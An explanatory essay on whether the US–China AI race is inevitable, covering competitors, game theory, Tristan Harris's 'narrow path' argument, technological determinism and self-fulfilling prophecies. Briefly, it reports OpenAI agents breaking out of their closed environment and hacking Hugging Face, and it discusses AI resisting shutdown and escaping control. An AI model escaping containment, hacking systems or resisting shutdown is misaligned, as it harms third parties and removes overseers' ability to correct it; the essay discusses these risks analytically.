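# Whether the AI race is inevitable

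## The AI race and the belief that nobody can stop it

The AI race is a competition in which companies and governments speed up the development of artificial intelligence because they fear a rival will get ahead. The main competitors are a few American companies, a larger number of Chinese companies, and both countries' governments. Many participants think the race is dangerous but believe nobody can leave it, because rivals will overtake anyone who slows down. Others, including the technology ethicist Tristan Harris, argue that the race is a choice.

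### Who is racing

Only a few companies, called frontier companies, build the most capable AI models of their time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three in real contention: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. The Chinese field is far more crowded. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai as an offshoot of Tsinghua University, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained without Nvidia chips. A deal among three companies would cover most of the American frontier, but in China probably only the government could make so many developers comply with one.

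Officials in Washington describe AI development as a race. President Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks.

It is less clear whether China is in the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not, at least in public, talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia ship some powerful chips to China. Gul likewise describes the Chinese effort as aimed more at practical uses, and the American one more at general intelligence. But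 Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China would never let any country dominate AI and was pursuing leadership for that reason, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao does not set policy, but his reasoning is the same as the American reasoning.

The two governments also talk to each other. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, though Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, while still competing for supremacy.

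### What the winner stands to gain

The most obvious reward for winning the race is money. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. For a company in that position, restraint has an immediate financial cost. When the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown in September 2026, AI stocks fell within days.

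Scientific and military advantage matter more to governments. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI will likely produce a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a very intelligent attacker, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before it makes much difference. Despite these doubts, a government that fears a rival could gain such an advantage may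 still race for it.

The largest prize is to be first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They regard it as a theoretical possibility for now, but one that could follow soon after AGI, because AI that is good at AI research could design a better successor, which could then do the same. If that happened, a lead of a few months might grow too large for any rival to close, and some writers think the leader could then take over the world.

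However, the winner might lose control of its AI system, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop it if it acted against their interests. This could happen even if the system had no malice. Training rewards what a system does, but why the system does it remains largely unknown, and almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI regained control and paused part of its model development in response.

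### How things stand in December 2026

American companies' lead over Chinese ones has grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares scores on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Part of the growth in the lead comes from a recent change in how the index is put together.

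Measured in time, the gap looks smaller. In September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which come mostly from China, trailed the frontier by three to six months. Tom's Hardware thinks the lag could grow to nine. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in third countries, and American laboratories have made it harder to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The engineer Sebastian Raschka takes each open-weight model and looks up when a closed model first reached the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that, by this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a 64-day-old Claude model on the day it was released, and that the usual lag was two to six months. These figures leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the real gap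 could be quite different.

A few months matter more than they would at a steady pace, because AI progress is speeding up, partly as a result of AI doing a good part of the work of building AI. The end point of that trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage at the start of 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

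In one experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

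Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development and contributing to about 90% of its staff's work. At the start of the year, it had led almost none. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but OpenAI describes a similar trend. In September, it announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. People are still better at choosing which questions are worth asking. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable and that progress could stall for lack of chips, electricity or that kind of judgement, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

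### Why stopping looks futile

People who believe nobody can stop the AI race argue that if one company or country stops developing AI, its rivals will carry on. The rivals will overtake it, gain the rewards, and decide how much care to take with the systems they build. On this view, stopping changes only who wins, and the result is worse if the one that stopped was more careful than its rivals.

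Bessent gave the best-known statement of this view at an event in Washington on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes him as saying, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this."

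Companies reason about one another in much the same way. Martin thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also sees a collective fatalism in the industry, the belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. This claim is weaker than Bessent's. It counts against a permanent ban, but it leaves open whether the technology arrives in three years or in thirty.

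Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a more moderate version of this view. In a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this account, stopping becomes futile only when the lead runs out, so the size of the lead is very important. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

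Qian also thinks that Americans overrate how quickly China could overtake them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of limited use without advanced chips, and China has too few of them. Nor are researchers returning to China in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This weakens the claim that a short slowdown would give China the lead, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a long one would. It also doesn't address the most important part of Bessent's statement, the prediction about how another government would respond.

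### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A few of its terms make arguments about stopping the AI race much easier to state, and examples from driving are a convenient way to learn them.

Two drivers, the *players*, approach each other on a narrow road in a country with no rule about which side to use. Each can keep to their own left or right. If both pick the same side they pass safely, and otherwise they crash. Both cars have the steering wheel on the left, which gives a better view of oncoming traffic when everyone keeps right. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A crash is worth 0, passing on the left 1 and passing on the right 2. Each cell of the table gives driver A's payoff and then driver B's.

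| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player's *best reply* is the choice with the highest payoff for that player, given what the other player does. If B keeps to the left side of the road, A's best reply is to keep left too, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If B keeps right, A's best reply is to keep right.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If neither driver chooses at random, this game has two equilibria: both keep left, or both keep right. Both drivers prefer the second. But if both are keeping left, neither can switch alone without causing a crash.

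When A cannot see what B will do, A has to estimate the probability, *p*, that B will keep left. A's average payoff is then *p* for keeping left and 2(1 − *p*) for keeping right, so keeping left is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. A driver who is fairly sure that others will keep left should therefore keep left too, even though everyone would be better off if they all kept right.

Sweden was in roughly this position until 1967. People drove on the left although most cars had the steering wheel on the left, and no driver could have fixed that alone. On the morning of 3 September that year, the whole country switched to driving on the right.

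## The argument that the race is a choice

Tristan Harris thinks that people could leave the AI race in the way that Swedish drivers stopped keeping left, by all changing course together. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit group known for its warnings about social media, and made this case in a TED talk in Vancouver in April 2025. The argument in the edited text of the talk, Harris's *The Narrow Path* (2025), has four premises:

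1. Almost nobody wants to go where the default path leads, the default path being the course AI development takes if nobody coordinates to change it.
2. Companies and governments stay on that path because they think it is inevitable.
3. Their belief is self-fulfilling, because people who hold it act in ways that make it come true.
4. If everyone knew that the path was unacceptable, and knew that everyone else knew, it would be rational to coordinate on finding another, even before anyone knew what the other was.

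Harris concludes that people are free to choose a different future from the one they are drifting into.

To support the first premise, Harris describes two directions AI could take. If companies release powerful AI to everyone, Harris expects chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more hacking, and more people able to do dangerous things with biology. If a few companies or governments keep it to themselves, Harris expects a dystopia of surveillance and concentrated power. The "narrow path" of the title runs between the two. On this path, anyone with power over AI is also responsible for its effects. Even this path requires people to control AI, which Harris doubts they can do reliably.

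At a TED conference, Harris asked who felt uncomfortable with the way companies were releasing AI, and almost everyone raised a hand. He then suggested that AI developers in China, France or the Middle East would feel the same if they knew the same facts. A show of hands from a TED audience that had just heard a warning is poor evidence of what the rest of the world wants. People can also be uneasy about the present course and still prefer it to a rival winning.

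The fourth premise differs between the edited text and the talk as Harris gave it. According to a transcript, Harris's *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2025), he told the audience that people must see that the current path is insane "and that there is another path". The edited text leaves out the second condition. The omission matters because agreeing that the race is unacceptable gives companies and governments a reason to hold talks and study their options, but not yet a reason to stop racing. For that, they also need to believe in an alternative that would hold.

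Harris proposes some first steps, such as making AI developers liable for harm, restricting AI companions for children and protecting whistleblowers. A country could take all of these steps without its rivals' agreement, which makes them easier to adopt but also means they leave the rivalry between countries in place.

### Earlier versions of the case

Other writers had already made parts of this argument. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned that describing AI development as a race was dangerous even if no race existed yet, because the description could help start one.

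In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future of their field, wrote an essay asking why people who feared that AI might kill everyone had barely considered slowing it down. Grace saw a double standard. Many of these people had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence, an extraordinarily ambitious project, yet they dismissed slowing down as unrealistic. Grace thought they were looking for reasons why slowing down could not work, and that with the same attitude they would have given up on technical safety research at the start. Grace concluded that slowing AI was probably a good idea, and certainly worth thinking about.

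Critics replied that a slowdown would restrain careful companies more than careless ones. They also worried that chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so that whoever resumed development first could make a sudden and dangerous leap. These are serious objections to the wisdom of slowing down, but neither implies that a slowdown is impossible.

Grace returned to the subject in TIME in 2023 with an analogy. A crowd is standing on thin ice, and there are riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, decides it would be better for someone more careful to sprint first, and endangers the whole crowd by sprinting. In an ordinary arms race, one side can get ahead and win. Grace argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, in which case hurrying could be a mistake even for the fastest competitor.

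Grace also points out that the people who run the race have different interests from everyone else. Most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the researchers and investors involved can have a large one. This is a problem for Harris's first premise, because even if almost nobody wants to go where the race leads, the few willing to risk it may be the ones making the decisions.

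### Whether people race because they think they must

People in the industry often describe AI as inevitable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. William Dally, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study suggests that such beliefs make a legislator's job easier, because there is no point in opposing something that nobody can prevent.

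*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same theme in essays that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published in 2024. Altman begins the story of AI with people learning to melt sand and turn it into computer chips, which makes AI look like the natural end of thousands of years of progress instead of the result of particular decisions. But he also writes that the path ahead is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", which implies that AI's arrival depends partly on what people want.

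People don't always believe what they say in public, and a chip company has an obvious interest in telling senators that restrictions are hopeless. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that the claim that another company will build AGI anyway gives each company an excuse to continue and each government an excuse to do nothing. The institute also doubted that AGI was close, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. AI progress since then, including the proof of a Millennium Prize problem, has weakened the case for that doubt, but the argument about excuses doesn't depend on AGI being far off.

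The institute also argued that warnings about extinction portray AI as all-powerful, which attracts investors and feeds the idea that the United States must keep ahead of China. This criticism applies to Harris, whose talk compares AI to a country of a million geniuses who never sleep. A listener could take that comparison as a reason for restraint or as a reason to build it first.

Even if companies and governments sincerely believe the race is inevitable, they might keep racing because they want the reward of reaching AGI first. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AGI will transform society itself creates pressure to be first. Somebody can feel that pressure without thinking the race is unstoppable. Harris also acknowledges the reward, and says that lawsuits and lost jobs look small to the companies by comparison.

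Harris's argument applies well to a company that races only because it fears its rivals, since it would be relieved if it became convinced that they were willing to stop. A company that races for the prize might instead see an opportunity to take the lead. Most competitors probably have both motives, so the second premise is likely to be partly true. The effect of changing people's beliefs depends on which motive is stronger.

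Harris's comparison with social media illustrates the problem. People at first doubted that social media was harmful, then suspected a moral panic, and finally called the harm inevitable. Harris replies that the harm came from a business model in which companies earned money by holding users' attention, and that they could have chosen another. But those companies were competing for attention, and one that made its product less addictive might have lost its users to the others. The industry as a whole may therefore have had a better option that no company could take on its own.

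### What "inevitable" can mean

Harris tests the claim of inevitability with a thought experiment. If no one on Earth wanted AI to take its present course, "would the laws of physics push AI into society on this path?" They would not, because people have to approve the budgets, order the chips and build the data centres.

This shows that the race is not physically necessary, which hardly anyone had claimed, but not that people who dislike an outcome can escape it. Suppose the front row at a concert stands up. The people behind them stand to see, and soon the whole audience is standing, less comfortable and with no better view than before. Nobody wanted this and no law of physics required it, but anyone who sits down alone will be unable to see the stage.

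The thought experiment also supposes that *no one* wants the present course, but some people do. It helps Harris's case that a few enthusiasts could not keep the race going by themselves, because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power. An agreement would have to cover everyone who controls that much computing power, which is far fewer people than everyone on Earth.

People who call the AI race inevitable may mean any of several things:

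| Sense of "inevitable" | What it means for the AI race | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Physically necessary | The laws of nature leave people no other course | People are able to act differently |
| Beyond any single actor's power to stop | If one company or country stopped, the rest would carry on | One actor could end the race by leaving it |
| Stable | While the others race, racing is each competitor's best reply | Some competitor would do better by slowing down alone |
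| Reached by every historical route | Any realistic course of history would have led to such a race | A realistic course of history would have avoided it |
| Very probable | The race will almost certainly continue, for whatever reason | There is good evidence that it may well end |

Sweden's old rule of driving on the left was stable, and no single driver could change it. The state still ended it by moving everybody at once to driving on the right, which was just as stable. Likewise, even if no single company or country can stop the AI race, all of them together might be able to. But Sweden had two advantages that the AI race lacks. Its government had authority over every driver, and once everyone drove on the right, nobody could gain by going back to the left.

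Something very probable can still be a choice. Nearly everyone will eat dinner tonight, and nobody is forcing them to. A forecaster who gives the race a 95% chance of continuing may only be predicting what people will choose.

Writers on AI often confuse these meanings. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes three opposed camps as determinist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe, the investor Marc Andreessen trusts markets and technology to bring prosperity, and the Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to deepen existing inequalities. But MIRI thinks governments could prevent the catastrophe by cooperating on an unprecedented scale. It is therefore predicting what will happen by default, much as Harris is, and calling for people to prevent it.

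Each side in the dispute needs a different sense of "inevitable." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that the United States can't pause because China won't requires only that no single country can stop the race. If true, this is a good reason not to pause alone, but not a reason to refuse an agreement under which both countries would pause. To argue against such an agreement, Bessent would have to show that China would turn it down or cheat, or that the United States would be better off racing even if China kept its word.

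For the same reason, Harris has to show much more than that the race is physically unnecessary. The fourth premise works only if the competitors have another arrangement that would last once they reached it, or can create one, for instance by detecting and punishing anyone who starts racing again.

Harris disputes only that people must build superintelligence at this speed and in this way, not that they will build it eventually. In the talk as given, Harris says that the current path "is not AI itself" and describes an alternative in which companies still release AI, but with different incentives. Someone who shares the industry's certainty that superintelligence will exist one day could still agree with Harris that hurrying towards it is a choice.

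Harris would like people to replace the word "inevitable" with "difficult". Believing that something is inevitable stops people from imagining or attempting anything else, whereas believing that it is difficult to avoid leaves them room to try. Suppose an attempt to end the race requires sacrifices worth *C* whether or not it works, success is worth *B*, and the probability of success is *p*. The attempt is worth making if *pB* is greater than *C*. Someone who thinks the race is inevitable believes that *p* is zero, and will never try. But if *B* is fifty times *C*, any chance above 2% is enough.

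So an attempt can be worthwhile even when it will probably fail, but not every attempt is, because some require much more sacrifice than others. Diplomatic talks require little, but a company that slows down first to set an example might lose its position for good, so it would need much better odds. The value of *p* may also depend on how many people think success is possible, which is why Harris calls the belief in inevitability a self-fulfilling prophecy.

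Harris says the nuclear test ban, limits on editing human embryos and the treaty that protects the ozone layer once looked just as unlikely, while conceding that AI is much harder than any of them. "But we haven't even really tried," Harris added in 2025, more than a year before the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown.

### Technological determinism

The strongest claims of inevitability rest on technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the strong form of determinism as the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. The paper credits determinists with taking hard limits seriously, such as the energy AI systems need, and with helping to chart the likely routes of AI progress. But it criticizes them for neglecting institutions and individuals, and so missing moments when people could change direction.

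In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a careful version of one determinist idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom reasons that even if governments stop funding a field, better instruments and knowledge from other fields will in time make its problems so easy that a tiny effort can solve them. AI benefited in this way from graphics chips developed for video games.

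Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be possible in principle but so hard to develop that people never manage it, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though the rest of science continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example.

A more practical weakness is that the conjecture has no deadline. It is consistent with a delay of ten years or two hundred, so it gives almost no guidance about the current race. Bostrom also does not treat it as proof that history had to go as it did. If history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere or not at all. People may also obtain a capability without using it, and the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. This last point favours those who want to slow down, since they hope reliable ways of controlling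 AI will arrive before superintelligence.

Multiple discovery is a different kind of evidence. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. This suggests that each would have appeared at about the same time even if one of those people had never been born.

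The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind, sees something similar in AI. In February 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computing power was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was bound to find what worked. On this account, the price of computing largely determines when a breakthrough can happen.

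Multiple discovery shows only that removing one discoverer makes little difference when many people are working on the same problem with the same tools. It doesn't show what would happen if most of them agreed to stop. A list of discoveries also leaves out what people could have discovered but didn't. In AI, two laboratories reaching the same result a few months apart is weak evidence that they worked independently, because laboratories study one another's work and sometimes train models on a rival's outputs.

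The history of penicillin, which Grace discusses in the 2022 essay, suggests that even a very valuable invention can go undeveloped for more than a decade. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The need was enormous, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

In *No True Scotland*, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas takes the objection further back in history. Maas collects cases in which premodern societies developed surprisingly different technologies, and argues that they should make people less confident that history could have followed only a few routes. Maas also considers how relevant such cases are to the modern era. They may be less relevant now, because ideas and goods cross borders so quickly that a society rarely has centuries to develop in isolation.

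Dafoe's own account of determinism, first published in 2015, best explains why restraint might fail. In this account, a society is at first free to ignore a new technology. But if another society gains an economic or military advantage by adopting it, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose resources, and perhaps its independence, to the other. Dafoe answers the well-known saying that technology only opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

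The main example is Japan, which by Dafoe's account had firearms in the early seventeenth century and gave them up. Its rulers brought the gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan was able to keep to this choice for about 200 years, until a stronger country interfered. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within about fifteen years Japan had a new government determined to learn everything it could from Western industry.

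Competition can have this effect without a war, because people anticipate what their rivals might do. Dafoe compares this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel, where an engineer can learn that a design will fail before anyone crashes. A government can likewise adopt a technology because it foresees that it would be worse off without it.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject determinism. When they study inventions closely, they find people arguing, making mistakes and choosing between designs, and nothing to suggest that the bicycle, for example, had to look the way it does. Some add that talk of inevitability takes away citizens' power to imagine alternatives. Dafoe replies that they are studying technology at too small a scale. In Dafoe's analogy, someone who studies ripples will notice the wind and the stones people throw, and may scoff at the idea that the Moon controls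 the water level, even though the Moon causes the tides. Dafoe also warns that a naive view of what is possible can lead people to waste effort where competition will cancel it out.

Dafoe's mechanism has two important limits when applied to AI. The first is that it depends on rivals who have not agreed to hold back. Perry could coerce Japan because the United States had never given up steamships or cannon. Japan's experience is a warning to any country considering pausing alone, but it is much weaker evidence about a pause that every serious rival had joined. A joint pause could still fail if a country gave in to the temptation to cheat.

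The other limit is that competition favours technologies that benefit whoever adopts them. Steamships and cannon did what their owners wanted. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would give them no lasting advantage, so competition gives them no good reason to build it. Competition could still push them to build it if they wrongly believed they could keep it under control.

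## How a belief can bring about the race it predicts

How hard companies and governments compete depends partly on what they think their rivals are doing. Harris's third premise, which builds on this, is that people who think the AI race is inevitable behave in ways that make it so. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and defined it as a belief that is false at first but becomes true because of the new behaviour it leads to.

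Merton's main example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its customers. Everyone who comes to withdraw money makes the queue longer and the rumour more believable. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its customers at once, so this one fails within two days, and whoever started the rumour can point to the failure as proof. Merton also describes two countries that think war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's moves with what it considers defensive ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause one.

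### When a belief can make itself true

A belief can bring about what it predicts only if it changes what people do and the situation has more than one equilibrium, so that people who believed something else could have settled into a different outcome. If there is only one equilibrium, a false alarm may cause a burst of activity, but people go back to their old behaviour once they learn the truth.

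Suppose two countries each decide how many billions to spend on AI every year. Each spends 10 if it expects the other to spend less than 40, and 90 if it expects 40 or more. If both expect 10, both spend 10, and if both expect 90, both spend 90. Each country's expectation is correct in both cases. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what they believe.

Now suppose both countries are spending 10 when A's intelligence service wrongly reports that B is about to spend 60. A raises its spending to 90. B notices and does the same. The report was wrong when A received it, but B ends up spending even more than the 60 reported. If the service had reported 35, a smaller mistake, A would still have spent 10. A could also have avoided the race by finding the mistake before B reacted. Once both are spending 90, accurate information no longer helps, because each country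 correctly sees the other spending 90. To get back to 10, both have to expect restraint from each other at the same time.

If each country instead spends 90 no matter what it expects, a prediction of a race is correct but doesn't affect the outcome. A more hopeful prediction wouldn't affect it either.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, which Merton calls a suicidal prophecy. A warning of heavy traffic may send so many drivers onto other roads that the jam never forms. Warnings about the AI race would work this way if they frightened governments into an agreement.

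The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that the people involved must misunderstand what is happening. Merton's depositors think the bank failed because it was unsound, and don't see that they caused it to fail. British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does, so Biggs counts this as a convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

If American officials think China was always going to race, and overlook how their own actions affect China, better information might change their minds. But if both governments already understand that each is racing because the other is, better information won't help, and they need a way to change course together, as Swedish drivers did.

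Biggs also explains why people act on weak evidence. A depositor loses very little by withdrawing money needlessly but may lose everything by waiting for proof. Someone who fears that China will build superintelligence first can reason the same way, since racing against a rival that isn't racing seems a small mistake compared with losing. But they would be underestimating the harm, because racing may provoke the rival into racing too and leave both sides less time to make their systems safe.

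Real bank runs are a weaker example of self-fulfilling prophecy than Merton's story suggests. Biggs reports that in the American panic of 1893, banks that closed temporarily looked much like banks that never closed, so runs did hit sound banks. But researchers have found little evidence that runs often destroyed sound banks. In Chicago in 1932, the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed had differed from the survivors before the panic began. People who predicted a bank's failure were often forecasting it correctly rather than causing it, and the same could be true of people who predict an AI race.

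### How the belief could feed the AI race

Belief in a race can most directly cause one by provoking a rival. When a state takes steps to defend itself, other states may see a threat and respond in kind, leaving everyone less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that talk of a race creates such a dilemma, because each country reads the other's investment as a sign of aggression, and each new round of investment makes the race look more real.

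In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing gives a rival a stronger reason to fear being dominated and may wrongly persuade it that mutual restraint is impossible. They take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. But they think no real opponent is like that, and that a country assuming its rival is certain to race may bring about the race it feared.

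People can also intensify the race without overestimating anyone, by reasoning that if they don't build a technology, somebody else will. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that some OpenAI researchers later became alarmed at the company's pace and left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had also left, started xAI in 2023.

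Each founder may have been right that staying out would not have stopped the others. But together they turned a field that Google had led into a contest between several companies. Nobody can know how fast Google would have moved without them. In 2017 it published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it released a competing chatbot only after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a success.

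Believing that agreement is impossible can also stop people from doing the work that would make it possible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke pointed out in The Wire China in 2025 that the international network of government AI safety institutes had left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. The American AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

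Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement. This may be only because few people thought the problem worth their time, so a sceptic could be wrong to take the shortage as evidence that enforcement is hopeless. More work might still fail to solve the problem.

Finally, people tend to accept what they can't change. The psychologist Kristin Laurin published three field studies of this in 2018. In one, San Francisco residents viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably once it took effect. In another, Ontario smokers were asked about their smoking in parks and on restaurant patios before and after it was banned there. Before the ban, they said they did about 15% of their smoking in those places, but afterwards they remembered having done only about 8% there. The third study found that Americans' attitudes to Donald Trump improved after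 the 2017 inauguration.

Laurin's participants could see these changes coming, yet their attitudes shifted when the changes arrived. This suggests that people may rationalise a race they think has begun more readily than one they merely expect. An earlier experiment by Aaron Kay and colleagues found an effect of expectation alone. Before the 2000 presidential election, they gave 288 people different forecasts of the result. Both Democrats and Republicans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if the candidate belonged to the other party.

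Neither set of studies concerned AI, and disliking a ban less is very different from helping to bring it about. The studies make it plausible that people who think the race is unstoppable will object to it less, but they don't show how much that affects the companies and governments in the race.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, so the fear was reasonable. But in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war and kept their programme small. The American project grew enormously that year. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had cost about $2 billion.

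In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon afterwards because its original purpose no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

This was not quite a self-fulfilling prophecy, because Germany knew too little about the American project to react to it and never joined the race. But the fear of a race with Germany helped to start one with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and wrote to Joseph Stalin that this meant they were working on a bomb. After the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority, and the Soviet Union tested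 one in 1949.

The missile gap of the late 1950s is closer to Merton's pattern. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, partly because of satellite photographs, American intelligence had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was about four.

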